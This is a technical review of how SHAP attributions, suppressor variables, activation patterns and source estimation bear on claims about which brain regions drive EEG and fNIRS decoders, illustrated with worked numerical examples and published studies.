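SHAP ranked features 3 and 0 highest among the eight recurrent units. Their correlations with component 2 are −0.67 and 0.42, respectively. Sharmin and Barmaki describe feature 6, which has a correlation of 0.65 with the same component, as the one encoding task-relevant lateral signals, although SHAP did not rank it in the top two.

Component 2 accounts for 45 percent of the variance in feature 3, 18 percent in feature 0 and 42 percent in feature 6. It leaves more than half of each feature's variance unexplained, and the prediction could depend on that unexplained part.

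The opposite signs also matter because component 2's contributions may cancel. Suppose the features are linear and standardised, and the rest of the network adds them up with the weights below. Principal components are uncorrelated, so each feature's correlation with component 2 is also how much the feature changes when the component rises by one standard deviation.

| Feature | Correlation with component 2 | Weight in the output | Effect of component 2 through this feature |
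|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.67 | 1.00 | −0.67 |
| 0 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| 6 | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Total | | | 0 |

In this example, features 3 and 0 have the largest SHAP values and all three correlations match the published ones, but component 2 has no effect on the output. The real network is nonlinear and has eight features, so the example does not describe it. But the published numbers are compatible with both a network that relies heavily on component 2 and one that does not use it.

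It is also unclear which model the SHAP values explain. Besides the network's own output layers, Sharmin and Barmaki trained XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, on the eight recurrent features. Its accuracy was 69.23 percent, which fits 36 right predictions out of 52, two more than always predicting "correct" would give. They say the SHAP values show what influenced "the model's final predictions", which could mean either model. The two models may use the same features differently, so an importance ranking for one may not hold for the other.

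Even a perfect ranking would mostly describe how the decoder reaches its usual prediction, "correct". It made that prediction for 42 of the 52 quiz answers in the reconstructed table, including 11 that were wrong. An average of absolute SHAP values includes those 11 errors, so a feature that pushed the decoder towards them would rank just as high as one that pushed it towards the right prediction.

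### What would test the lateral claim

The published results support only the claim that, in one trained model, the two recurrent features with the largest SHAP values correlate weakly to moderately with a component that gives somewhat more weight to the lateral channels. They do not show that the predictions depend on those channels, or that lateral activity differs between right and wrong answers.

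A test of the regional claim would begin with the decoder's accuracy on new people. With 16 participants, a researcher could train on 15, test on the remaining one and repeat this for each person, choosing the network's settings without using the test person's answers. The researcher should compare the resulting accuracy with that of predicting "correct" for every answer. They could also shuffle the right and wrong labels within each person and retrain, repeating this many times. If the real labels don't give clearly better results than the shuffled ones, there is little reason to ask which region the predictions come from.

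If the decoder does pass, the researcher could find out how much it relies on each region by treating the eight lateral channels as one player and the eight middle channels as the other. Only four groups are then possible: neither region, either one alone, or both. The lateral region's Shapley value is

φ(lateral) = ½ [v(lateral) − v(neither)] + ½ [v(both) − v(middle)]

where v is the decoder's output with the channels of any absent region replaced by background recordings. This includes every component and every latent feature, so contributions that cancel inside the network also cancel in the result. Repeating it for networks trained from different starting weights would show whether the balance between the regions depends on chance during training.

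To find out which region carries more information, the researcher could instead train one decoder on only the lateral channels and another on only the middle channels, then test both on the same new people. If the lateral decoder predicted better for most of them, that would be evidence that the lateral channels carry more usable information about quiz performance. If the two did equally well, the claim that the lateral channels carry more would have no support, even if a decoder using all 16 channels relied more on the lateral ones.

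A simpler analysis, without a decoder, would subtract each person's average signal during wrong answers from their average during right answers, separately for the two regions, and test whether the size of this difference varies between regions. Finding a significant difference in the lateral channels but not in the middle ones would not show that the regions differ, because the two results could fall just on either side of the significance threshold. With only 16 people, the comparison might well be inconclusive. Even a clear result would apply to channels on the forehead, whose signals include blood flow in the scalp.

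## Why channels without task information receive attribution

Channels without task information can receive attribution even when the SHAP values are exact and the decoder is well trained, because channels on the same head share much of their signal. Different decoders can therefore make identical predictions from different channels, and a decoder can use one channel to cancel the noise in another.

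### Identical channels

Suppose two channels, a and b, have identical recordings because conductive gel has spread between their electrodes. The decoders f = a, f = (a + b)/2 and f = 3a − 2b then give the same output on every trial, so no amount of data could show that one predicts better than another. Their marginal SHAP values still differ. On a trial where both channels are 2 units above average, they are:

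| Decoder | SHAP value of a | SHAP value of b |
|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 0 |
| (a + b)/2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3a − 2b | 6 | −4 |

The training method determines which of these decoders a researcher gets. A ridge penalty, which discourages large squared weights, leads to the equal split. A lasso penalty, which discourages large absolute weights, rules out the third decoder but penalises the first two equally. With no penalty, gradient descent changes both channels' weights by the same amount at every step, so any difference between their random starting values remains after training. Conditional SHAP values would be 1 and 1 for all three decoders.

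Exact redundancy is common in EEG even when no two channels are identical. Many laboratories subtract the average of all electrodes from each one, which makes the channels add up to zero at every moment. Adding the same number to every channel's weight therefore leaves a linear decoder's output unchanged, but it changes the SHAP values. A channel with a weight of zero in one version of the decoder has a nonzero weight in all the others.

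Neighbouring electrodes usually record similar but not identical signals. One decoder then fits the data only slightly better than others that weight these electrodes differently, and a few extra trials may be enough to move most of the weight from one electrode to its neighbour.

### An electrode that records only blinks

A suppressor variable receives attribution for a different reason, as the electrode that recorded only jaw tension did in the earlier example. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* gives a general form of this. Let channel 1 record a brain signal s, which follows the target, plus blinks ρ. Channel 2 is an electrode beside the eye that records only the blinks:

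x₁ = a₁s + d₁ρ

x₂ = d₂ρ

The numbers a₁, d₁ and d₂ are the strengths with which each signal reaches each electrode. If people blink equally often in all conditions, channel 2 has no association with the target. A linear decoder nevertheless needs it to recover s exactly, with the weights

w₁ = 1/a₁ and w₂ = −d₁/(a₁d₂)

The weight w₂ is larger in magnitude when the eye electrode picks up blinks more weakly, because the decoder has to amplify the blink signal more before subtracting it. With a₁ = d₁ = 1, w₂ is −1 if d₂ is 1, but −4 if d₂ is 0.25.

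A SHAP value multiplies a channel's weight by its reading, so d₂ cancels. If blinks average zero in the background set, the SHAP value of channel 2 is −(d₁/a₁)ρ, which is the blink noise that comes in through channel 1 with its sign reversed. The suppressor therefore receives more attribution when the useful channel is noisier. If the noise is typically three times as large as the brain signal, the eye electrode's SHAP values are typically three times as large as the decoder's output.

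### When the noise is only partly shared

Real electrodes rarely record exactly the same noise. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* analyses a case in which the noise in two channels is correlated but not identical. The target y is +1 or −1, equally often, and

x₁ = y + η₁

x₂ = η₂

Let the noise terms η₁ and η₂ have variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8. Their standard deviations are 0.894 and 0.707, so the best prediction of η₁ from x₂ is 0.8 × (0.894/0.707) × x₂, or about 1.01x₂. The best linear decoder subtracts this prediction from channel 1:

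f = x₁ − 1.01x₂

The subtraction lowers the noise variance from 0.8 to 0.29 and raises the accuracy from 87 to 97 percent. A decoder with only channel 2 would be right 50 percent of the time, which is chance level. Even so, channel 2 has a slightly larger weight than channel 1 in the decoder that uses both.

Marginal SHAP values are easy to derive for a linear decoder. On average, an absent channel contributes its weight times its mean, and a present one contributes its weight times its actual reading. Adding channel i therefore changes the average output by

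φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − mean of xᵢ)

This change is the same whichever other channels are present, so it is also the Shapley value. Both means are zero here. On a trial with x₁ = 1.5 and x₂ = 0.6, the SHAP values are 1.5 and −0.61, which sum to the output of 0.89. Over many trials, assuming normally distributed noise, the average absolute SHAP values are 1.12 for channel 1 and 0.57 for channel 2. Channel 2 therefore receives about a third of the total, even though it has no association with the target.

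In this example, keeping the signs of the SHAP values and averaging them within each class would remove channel 2's attribution. Its values average zero in both classes, while channel 1's average +1 in one and −1 in the other. For any linear decoder, the difference between a channel's two class averages is its weight times the difference in its mean reading between the classes. This is zero for a suppressor, but only because its mean reading is the same in both classes, and a researcher could compare those means without a decoder.

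### Extraction filters and activation patterns

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes the weights that recover a signal from the places where it appears. The weights form an extraction filter. An activation pattern shows how strongly, and with which sign, the recovered signal is present in each channel.

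A filter amplifies the signal of interest and suppresses everything else, and its weights reflect both. In one example, the two conditions differ only in channel 1, but the best linear classifier gives channel 2 twice as much weight. Both weights are positive because the noise in the two channels is negatively correlated, so adding the channels cancels it. Neither the size nor the sign of a weight therefore shows how a channel responds to the task.

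Time points can be suppressors too. If a decoder corrects for a drifting baseline by subtracting the signal level just before a picture appeared from the response to it, the decoder gives large weights to that earlier period. A reader might mistake these weights for evidence that brain activity contained information about the picture before it appeared.

For a decoder with one output ŝ, the activation pattern is

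aᵢ = Cov(xᵢ, ŝ) / Var(ŝ)

where Cov is the covariance and Var the variance across samples. For several outputs, the formula becomes

A = Σₓ W Σŝ⁻¹

Each column of W is a filter, and the corresponding column of A is its matching pattern. Σₓ and Σŝ are the covariance matrices of the channels and the outputs, respectively.

In the example with correlated noise, channel 1 has a variance of 1.8, channel 2 has a variance of 0.5, and their covariance is 0.506. The output's covariance with channel 1 is 1.8 − 1.01 × 0.506 ≈ 1.29, and with channel 2 it is 0.506 − 1.01 × 0.5 ≈ 0. Dividing both by the output's variance, which is also 1.29, gives the pattern (1, 0). This matches how the example was built, with the target at full strength in channel 1 and absent from channel 2.

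Haufe and colleagues prove that each linear decoder has exactly one such pattern if no output is a weighted sum of the others and the part of the channel signals that the outputs don't explain is uncorrelated with the outputs. Filters are proportional to patterns, and so safe to read directly, only if the channels are also uncorrelated with one another. They note that real brain recordings hardly ever meet this requirement.

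The formula gives the pattern of the decoder's output, which may still contain noise. If a penalty on large weights makes the decoder subtract only 0.5x₂, some of the shared noise remains in the output and the pattern becomes (1.09, 0.18). Channel 2 then appears on the map again, although it is still unrelated to the target.

Activation patterns also remove the ambiguity between identical channels. All three decoders in the earlier table have the pattern (1, 1), because the formula uses only the recordings and the output, which are the same for all three. However, the pattern for the decoder f = a includes b, a channel it never uses, so an activation pattern does not reliably show what would happen if one electrode failed.

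For a decoder fitted by ordinary least squares, the pattern is proportional to the covariance between each channel and the target. Computing that covariance one channel at a time would give the same map without a decoder.

### Changing what the Shapley value divides

The credit that channel 2 receives depends on the choice of v in the Shapley formula. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* derives the result for several choices. Applied to the example above, with weights from ordinary regression, they give:

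| What v measures | Channel 1 | Channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output on the trial (1.5, 0.6), marginal replacement | 1.50 | −0.61 |
| Output on the same trial, conditional replacement | 1.02 | −0.13 |
| R² over all trials, with a new model for each set of channels | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| R² over all trials, using only the full model | 0.78 | 0 |

With conditional replacement, channel 2 gets no credit when it is added first, because knowing only x₂ does not change the expected output. It does get credit when it is added after channel 1, because x₂ shows how much of x₁ is noise. The Shapley value averages these two contributions, so it is smaller than the marginal value but not zero.

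The first R² row follows Lipovetsky and Conklin's original method. Channel 1 alone explains 56 percent of the target's variance, channel 2 alone explains none, and together they explain 78 percent. The method credits channel 2 with half of the 22-percentage-point improvement.

The method in the last row avoids refitting by splitting the full model's R² into one term per channel. Each term is the channel's standardised weight times its correlation with the target. Channel 2's correlation is zero, so its term is zero whatever its weight. The zero comes from the correlation rather than from the Shapley formula. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, caution that the result holds only for this example and this approximation.

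The other methods that assigned no importance to channel 2 also used the joint statistics of the channels. One of them, the feature importance ranking measure (FIRM), calculates how much the decoder's average output varies with one channel's reading when the other channels take the values that normally accompany that reading. When x₂ is high, x₁ tends to be high too, and their effects on the output cancel.

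### The statistical association property

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a requirement for attribution methods. A method has the statistical association property if a significant nonzero attribution to a single feature always means the feature is statistically associated with the target. Marginal and conditional SHAP values, plain gradients and integrated gradients all lack this property, as the two-channel example shows.

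They argue that people mostly want attributions for three purposes, and that each of them requires the property:

- To check a model or its data, an expert compares the highlighted features with what is already known.
- To make a discovery, a researcher looks for features that nobody had linked to the target.
- To choose an intervention, someone looks for a feature whose change would alter the outcome itself, and not just the prediction.

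A suppressor can mislead all three. In EEG, a reviewer who sees high attribution at the eye electrodes may reject the decoder for relying on eye movements. If those electrodes are suppressors, the decoder is removing eye movements from its output. The sleep models mentioned at the start of the report could produce the same SHAP map, even though their eye signals were informative about sleep.

A decoder's weights do not have a fixed meaning. If the noise in two channels is independent and both contain the target signal, weights of 1 and −1 combine two pieces of evidence. If the channels share noise and only one contains the signal, the same weights remove the noise. *Explainable AI needs formalization* concludes that a method that examines only the model, and not how its inputs are related, cannot tell these cases apart.

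This argument is convincing for SHAP maps presented as findings about the brain. But the property is only a minimum requirement, as the paper says. It may exclude few EEG channels, because electrical signals spread across the scalp and a task signal reaches many electrodes at least weakly. Real suppressors are also rarely completely unrelated to the task. If people blink slightly less when they concentrate, an eye electrode is associated with the task and passes the test, even if the decoder mainly uses it to cancel noise.

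### What SHAP gets right about the model

One reply is that SHAP values are meant to describe the decoder, not the data. Channel 2 influences the decoder's output, so a method that gave it zero attribution would be wrong about the decoder.

In the example with correlated noise, replacing channel 2 with recordings from other trials lowers the accuracy from 97 to 81 percent. That is worse than the 87 percent achieved with channel 1 alone, because the decoder is now subtracting unrelated noise. SHAP values are therefore a better guide than the activation pattern to which electrodes a brain-controlled wheelchair needs, since the activation pattern would suggest that channel 2 is dispensable.

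The statement "the decoder uses eye blinks" is ambiguous. The output changes if someone edits the recording so that only the eye electrode changes, but when the person actually blinks, both electrodes change together and the output stays the same. Marginal SHAP values describe the first case, but the statement sounds like it describes the second, where it is false.

So the reply is a good defence of SHAP, but it does not justify drawing conclusions about brain regions from a SHAP map.

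### How often uninformative channels rank highly

Another reply is that suppressors may cause little trouble in practice. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, point out that the examples against weight maps had weak signals, and test a wider range using electrocorticography (ECoG), in which electrodes lie directly on the brain's surface.

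The researchers started with five minutes of resting activity from one patient with epilepsy and kept 38 usable channels. To simulate an experiment, they randomly labelled moments in the recording as condition A or B. After cleaning, 60 trials of A and 56 of B remained. They added an artificial response lasting about a second to each A trial, in anywhere from 2 to all 38 channels, and varied its strength from 1 to 8 times the standard deviation of the average B signal. Because they had added the signal, they knew which channels contained it.

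Two linear classifiers were trained on each version of the data, a support vector machine and a sparse method that learns how much weight to give each channel and can drop channels altogether. Both sometimes ranked channels without the signal above channels with it, but only when the signal was weak. In most cases, a channel without the signal was unlikely to reach the top ten.

Testing each channel separately also flagged some channels that contained no signal when the signal was more than four times the noise, despite a correction for multiple comparisons. Channel-by-channel tests are therefore not a safe ground truth for judging other maps.

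The study is reassuring for strong signals that appear in many channels. However, Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda report that in real ECoG data, typically only 2 to 20 percent of channels respond selectively to a condition. That is at most about eight of 38 channels, so any list of ten must include at least two without the signal. Scalp EEG is also closer to their weak-signal cases, because the brain's response on a single trial is usually small compared with background activity.

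The study did not vary how strongly the noise was correlated between channels, and this correlation creates suppressors. In the two-channel example, the ratio of the weights is −1.01 however strong the target signal is, because it depends only on the noise. A strong signal can still reduce the problem when a classifier has a penalty on its weights, because cancelling noise then brings less benefit. But this depends on the classifier, and the study examined weights rather than SHAP values. How often suppressors rank highly on the SHAP maps of deep EEG decoders is still unknown.

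### When single channels are uninformative but pairs are not

Martin and Haufe argue that the statistical association property is too narrow because it considers one channel at a time. In their example, the target is the product of two independent inputs. If each input is +1 or −1 with equal probability, neither is associated with the target alone, but together they determine it completely. Something similar could happen in EEG if two regions are synchronised during a task but not during rest, while the activity at each electrode looks the same in both conditions. A method with the property would give both electrodes zero, although together they contain all the information about the condition.

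The difficulty is to credit such pairs without also crediting suppressors. Both kinds of channel are useless alone and useful in combination. Martin and Haufe argue that data cannot separate them without knowledge of what causes what, and illustrate this with a blood test for diabetes. The glucose reading G follows

G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + U

where C is the carbohydrate content of the patient's breakfast, Y is 1 for patients with diabetes and 0 for others, and U is random variation. Breakfast has no effect on whether the patient has diabetes. But it matters for interpreting the reading. With their numbers, a reading of 130 almost certainly means diabetes after a small breakfast (C = 20) and almost certainly does not after a large one (C = 110).

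Ordinary Shapley values therefore give large breakfasts a negative contribution, as though they protected against diabetes. In a second simulated example, a high body mass index also appeared to lower the risk, although the simulation was built so that a high index increased it. Two causes of the same reading become associated once the reading is known, which statisticians call collider bias.

Their alternative, cc-Shapley (short for "causal context Shapley"), changes how the other features enter the calculation. An ordinary Shapley value asks what a feature adds once the others have been observed. The new version asks what it adds if someone had set the others to fixed values:

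importance of Xⱼ in context S = E[Y | Xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

Here E[Y | …] is the expected value of the target, and do(S) means that the features in S are set from outside, so they no longer depend on their usual causes. A glucose reading set by hand doesn't depend on breakfast or diabetes, so breakfast provides no information about the target and receives zero attribution. The glucose reading keeps its attribution, including the part that comes from correcting it for breakfast.

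The method requires a diagram of which variables cause which, and Martin and Haufe acknowledge that obtaining one is usually difficult. It also requires two models for every combination of a feature and a context, and they have not yet developed a version for large numbers of features.

A more basic problem with EEG channels is that setting the other electrodes to fixed values would change nothing. According to one of the paper's lemmas, a context makes no difference if nothing in it causes the target or the feature under study, and the voltage at one electrode causes neither the task nor the voltage at another electrode. Every cc-Shapley value would therefore reduce to the association between one channel and the target, and the two electrodes that are informative only as a pair would get zero again. The method might be more useful for signals from inside the brain, where one region can influence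 another, but researchers would first have to estimate those signals and know how they affect each other.

### Activation patterns for nonlinear models

The formula for activation patterns applies to linear decoders, but most SHAP maps come from deep networks. Two methods published in 2025 extend the idea to nonlinear decoders.

Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models*, deal with models whose output is a sum of curves, one for each feature, sometimes with extra terms for pairs. A curve can rise steeply even if its feature is only a suppressor. Their method, PatternGAM, takes each curve separately and fits it to the target with a logistic regression:

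corrected curve = b × original curve + d

If the curve has no association with the target, the fitted b is zero apart from sampling error and the corrected curve is flat. The method did significantly better than popular attribution methods on artificial images with known answers.

Clark and colleagues also applied PatternGAM to a model that predicts deaths from hospital records, where it distinguished feature roles that an ordinary reading would confuse. Some features were informative alone but unused by the model, and some were suppressors with no information about mortality. Others were somewhat informative, but the model used them in the opposite direction to their association with mortality. An EEG researcher could use PatternGAM on a model that adds up curves for each channel's band power, but it does not apply directly to a deep network that mixes channels in its first layers.

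PatternLocal works with any network. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, begin with a linear approximation of the network around one sample, which can come from KernelSHAP or from gradients. They then take real training samples, give more weight to those close to the sample under study, and calculate an activation pattern for the approximation:

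aᵢ = Cov(xᵢ, ỹ) / (Var(ỹ) + λ)

Here ỹ is the output of the linear approximation, and λ is a small number that keeps the estimate stable when few samples are nearby.

The PatternLocal demonstration has three inputs, x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d. The target is the sign of s₁s₂, so x₃ contains only noise. The best decoder computes (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), which cancels the noise and leaves s₁s₂. At a point where s₁ = 1 and s₂ = −1, the gradient is proportional to (−1, 1, 2), so the uninformative input has the largest component. PatternLocal's formula changes this to (−1, 1, 0).

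The derivation uses covariances from the whole dataset, but giving more weight to nearby samples changes them. If d has a variance of 1 and the weights follow a normal curve, the pattern at the same point is proportional to (−1, 1, 1) when the curve's standard deviation is 1, and to (−1, 1, 0.2) when it is 3. As the neighbourhood shrinks, the pattern approaches the original gradient. Suppressors disappear only when the neighbourhood is wide, which makes the explanation less specific to the sample being explained.

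On artificial images, PatternLocal clearly outperformed the other attribution methods in the nonlinear tasks, and its advantage over the linear approximation alone grew as more of the noise was shared between pixels. In the hardest task, however, simple edge detectors did as well as PatternLocal or better. Gjølbye and colleagues tuned each method's settings, including the neighbourhood width, on images for which they knew the right answer, but researchers who study brain recordings don't have such answers and so can't tune the methods this way.

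Results on MRI scans with artificial lesions were mixed. The main score measured how far a map's attribution would have to move to match the true lesions, as a fraction of the largest possible distance, so lower is better. With the full maps, PatternLocal scored 0.166 and a SHAP-type gradient method scored 0.102. When only the areas with the highest attribution counted, PatternLocal was best, at 0.102 against 0.158. Even then, 83 percent of its attribution lay outside the lesions, compared with 55 percent for the gradient method, although the gradient method's results varied widely between scans.

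Gjølbye and colleagues also tried PatternLocal on EEG recordings of imagined movement and describe the explanations as physiologically plausible, but a map can look plausible whether or not it includes suppressors. A stronger test would be to add the same artificial noise to an informative channel and an otherwise empty one, retrain the network, and check whether PatternLocal assigns attribution to the noise-only channel.

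## From a sensor to a place in the brain

Finding the tissue that produced a channel's signal requires a model of how signals travel from inside the head to the sensors. Neither SHAP values nor principal components provide such a model.

### How one source reaches many electrodes

EEG has a simple and accurate model of this kind, which Haufe and colleagues write as

x = Ls + ε

Here x lists the voltages at the electrodes at one moment, s lists the strength of the electrical activity at every modelled place in the brain, and ε is everything else. Each column of L, the leadfield matrix, contains the voltages that one source of strength 1 would produce at all the electrodes. A single matrix is enough to relate s to x because, at the frequencies that matter in EEG, signals spread through the head almost instantly and contributions from different places add up.

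In an invented example, three electrodes run from front to back along the middle of the head. Sources 1 to 3 point straight at the scalp. Source 4 is in the wall of a fold in the cortex, so it points parallel to the scalp, towards the back of the head.

| Electrode | Source 1, under Fz | Source 2, under Cz | Source 3, under Pz | Source 4, under Cz, parallel to the scalp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fz | 3 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
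| Cz | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Pz | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

If only source 4 is active, with a strength of 3, the electrodes read −6, 0 and 6. The 0 is at Cz, directly above the source, and the strongest signals are at the electrodes in front of and behind it.

A different arrangement, with source 1 at a strength of −2, source 3 at 2 and nothing active under Cz, also gives readings of −6, 0 and 6. Adding half of each arrangement together gives the same readings, as do infinitely many other mixtures. No decoder or attribution method can tell these arrangements apart, because the recordings are identical. Extra electrodes rule out some arrangements but still leave many, because a realistic head model has thousands of possible source locations, each with three directions, and an EEG cap has at most a few hundred electrodes.

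The choice of reference electrode also changes the readings. With Fz as the reference, the readings of −6, 0 and 6 become 0, 6 and 12, and Pz has the strongest reading. With Pz as the reference, they become −12, −6 and 0, and Fz has the strongest. Subtracting the average of all the electrodes leaves these readings unchanged, but it would turn the 3, 9 and 3 produced by source 2 into −2, 4 and −2. The brain activity is the same in every case, so a map's strongest channel depends partly on which reference the researchers chose.

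### What source estimation adds and assumes

Source estimation works backwards from the electrode recordings to their sources in the brain. It needs a leadfield, which researchers calculate from a scan of the person's head or a standard head model. The leadfield must use the same reference as the recordings. Source estimation also needs an assumption to select one of the many arrangements of sources that fit the recordings.

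In the example, a program that assumes a single active source would return source 4 with a strength of 3. One that minimises the sum of squared strengths would return −1.06 for source 1, 1.06 for source 3 and 1.41 for source 4. Both answers reproduce the readings exactly. If the activity came from sources 1 and 3, the single-source program would place it under Cz, where there was no activity.

An activation pattern is a suitable input for source estimation because, like the voltages themselves, it is a weighted sum of the leadfield's columns:

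a = Lp

where p gives the strength of the recovered signal at each place in the brain. Haufe and colleagues tested this on five signals in the alpha range, which they extracted from resting EEG. For each one, they looked for the single source that best explained the activation pattern, then did the same with the extraction filter. The voltages from the best source correlated with the patterns at 0.96 to 0.98, but with the filters at only 0.27 to 0.56. All five filters had their largest weights at central electrodes, although three of the signals came from the back of the brain. The program also placed the filters' sources as close to the surface as it could.

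The high correlations show that one source is enough to explain each pattern, but not that there was only one, as the three-electrode example demonstrates. The locations are more believable because they match other findings on alpha rhythms in the visual and motor areas.

The sign of a SHAP value shows whether a channel raised or lowered the decoder's output relative to the baseline, not whether its voltage was positive or negative. Suppose a decoder recovers source 4 by subtracting Fz from Pz. When the electrodes read −6, 0 and 6, its output is 12, and with a baseline of zero the SHAP values are 6, 0 and 6. The value for Fz is positive because a negative reading with a negative weight raises the output. Many maps take absolute values, which discards the signs.

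A source estimation program will return an answer from these numbers. A program that minimises squared strengths would assign 2.57 each to sources 1 and 3, −1.71 to source 2 and 0 to source 4, even though only source 4 was active.

Activation patterns also have limits. If two brain processes always occur together, the pattern for one also includes the channels that pick up the other. Noise left in a decoder's output also appears in its pattern, so Haufe and colleagues suggest checking the decoder's accuracy before interpreting the pattern. They also point out that the linear model holds only for the raw voltages. Calculating the power of a brain rhythm at each electrode involves squaring the signal, so if a decoder receives those power values, a linear pattern of them can't recover the true sources.

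### Light through the scalp

An fNIRS channel responds mainly to the tissue between its light source and its detector, so the strongest channel indicates location better than it does in EEG. But the signal comes from a limited depth. *Threshold optimization in separating cortical and extracerebral hemodynamics using principal component analysis* gives the usual distance between source and detector as about 30 millimetres, which puts the conventional midpoint of the channel 15 millimetres deep. The scalp and skull take up much of that depth, so the channel reaches only the outer part of the cortex, and deeper structures can't appear on the map even if the task depends on them.

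According to *Transformer-based deep learning model for predicting fNIRS short-channel signals*, the scalp and skull add signals to a channel that can imitate or hide brain activity, including the heartbeat, breathing and slow waves in blood pressure. Filtering removes the heartbeat, which is much faster than the blood response in the brain. Lemaire, Barone and colleagues (2026) explain in *Optimizing short-channel regression in fNIRS* that the slow waves are harder to remove because they repeat about 0.05 to 0.15 times per second. Their experiment alternated ten-second sounds or videos with pauses of about ten seconds, so its cycle repeated about 0.05 times per second, within the range of the slow waves.

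A common remedy is to add short-separation channels, which measure almost only the scalp because the detector is less than 15 millimetres from the light source. Suppose a short channel rises by 2 units during a task and a nearby long channel rises by 1.2. If the long channel usually changes by 0.5 for each unit of change in the short one, the scalp accounts for 1.0 of the long channel's rise. That leaves 0.2, a sixth of the rise, to attribute to the brain.

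Lemaire and colleagues compared ten ways of making this correction. Sixteen adults watched and listened to recordings of everyday things, such as birds and moving cars. The study used 15 long channels over the visual and auditory areas and eight short ones. Without correction, the results for oxygenated hemoglobin were uninterpretable. The best methods converted all the short channels into uncorrelated components and used these to correct each long channel. Methods that paired each long channel with the nearest short one, or with the one it correlated with most, performed worse.

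They scored each method mainly by how many channels responded where earlier research predicts a response, at the back of the head for videos and at the sides for sounds. This is reasonable for seeing and hearing, because those locations are well known, but it would be circular in a study of quiz performance that is trying to find the location. The defaults also differ between popular analysis programs. Homer3 mainly uses the nearest short channel, the recommended option in MNE-NIRS is the average of all short channels, and the NIRS Brain AnalyzIR Toolbox uses all their principal components.

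Comparing long and short channels afterwards gives weaker evidence than correcting the signal. *Functional near-infrared spectroscopy pre-ictal oscillations recorded simultaneously with stereo-EEG* looked for changes in blood oxygen before epileptic seizures, and found significantly larger changes in long channels than in the nearest short ones. But for each seizure, the study compared the long channel with the strongest statistical result to a short channel chosen only for being nearby. The strongest of many channels will usually show a larger change than one chosen for its position, even if both record only the scalp. The study acknowledges that it can't exclude a contribution from outside the brain.

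### Which region lies under the channel

To name the region under an fNIRS channel, researchers need to know where the channel sits on each person's head. They often use software that simulates how light spreads through a standard head and calculates a channel's specificity, the share of its light that falls within a chosen region. *Cortical activity during painful and non-painful stimulation* accepted channels with a specificity of at least 10 percent, so a channel could count towards a region of interest even if 90 percent of its light fell outside that region.

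The simulation also assumes that the cap is in the right place. *Group-level test–retest reliability assessment using systemic physiology augmented functional near-infrared spectroscopy* cautions that if researchers place the cap inconsistently, they can't conclude that a channel measures the same region in each person and session. Some studies record the position of every light source and detector with a scanner or a magnetic tracker, but this can fail too. In *How choice and motor mimicry affect affiliation*, the recorded positions looked wrong for 13 participants, so the study used the average coordinates for them. In *Temporal patterns of prefrontal hemodynamics during Tai Chi, Baduanjin, and Liuzijue*, a 2026 plan for a study of the forehead, researchers will measure the positions at every session and refit the cap if the sensors are on average more than 10 millimetres from their positions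 in the participant's first session.

Even perfect sensor coordinates only give positions on the outside of the head, and the brain underneath differs from person to person. *Linking brain activation to clinical outcomes* matched scanned sensor positions to a standard brain atlas. It notes that using each participant's own anatomy would have been more accurate, but many participants had no MRI scan. The fNIRS quiz study used even less information, naming its regions from the position of a headband.

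### What 38 teams found in the same recordings

The analysis itself adds uncertainty. Yücel, Luke and colleagues (2025) measured this in *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience* by giving the same two fNIRS datasets to 38 research teams. The teams tested fixed hypotheses about where the brain would respond, using whatever methods they thought best. No two teams used the same procedure.

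For one dataset, the teams judged whether a group of people responded to sounds in particular brain regions. At least 80 percent of the teams agreed on five of the seven hypotheses, and 81 percent found that speech activates the left Heschl's gyrus, a part of the auditory cortex. This agreement is encouraging evidence that a response exists, but weaker evidence of where it comes from. Heschl's gyrus lies inside a deep fold at the side of the brain, so much of the light in a channel above it probably passes through neighbouring cortex. The hypothesis had already named the region, and a response in the neighbouring cortex would have led many teams to the same answer.

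Agreement was lower when the teams analysed individuals. Ten people tapped their fingers, which should activate the motor cortex on the opposite side of the brain. This is among the best-established findings about brain localisation, yet on average only 44 percent of the teams reported the expected response to two seconds of left-hand tapping. Combining both hands and longer tapping raised this to 54 percent. For left-hand tapping, the average was 52 percent in the six people with clearer signals and 31 percent in the other four.

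About half of the teams grouped channels into regions before testing them, while 29 percent tested individual channels. This choice was associated with the teams' answers for nine of the 47 combinations of hypothesis and participant, but none remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Yücel and colleagues also stress that agreement between teams does not show that their answers are accurate, because the true answer is unknown in real recordings. A decoder study involves many of the same choices about cleaning the signal and adds others, so its map is unlikely to be more certain than these results for individuals.

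### Adding up electrodes by lobe

Many EEG studies get from channels to regions without a leadfield, by adding up attributions as Ma and Wang do for their five groups of electrodes. Their total for region r is

S(r) = Σ s̄(c), summed over the channels c assigned to region r

where s̄(c) is the channel's average attribution over the recordings.

In the three-electrode example, the SHAP values of 6, 0 and 6 would give totals of 6 for the frontal region, 0 for the central and 6 for the parietal, even though the only active source was under the central electrode. The formula adds up the channels' attributions correctly, but averaging over recordings would not fix this error, because it comes from how the voltages spread and not from chance.

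Assigning a channel to a region is also harder when the channel is the difference between two electrodes. Some of the models received differences between neighbouring electrodes for one of the datasets, a large collection of normal and abnormal hospital recordings. For abnormal recordings, the five most important channels of the foundation model CBraMod were F8–T4, FP2–F8, T3–T5, T5–O1 and T6–O2. Ma and Wang describe these as highly concentrated in the temporal region and consistent with abnormal discharges in the temporal lobe. Going by the electrode names, only T3–T5 has both electrodes over that region. Three of the others pair a temporal electrode with a frontal or occipital one, and FP2–F8 pairs two frontal electrodes.

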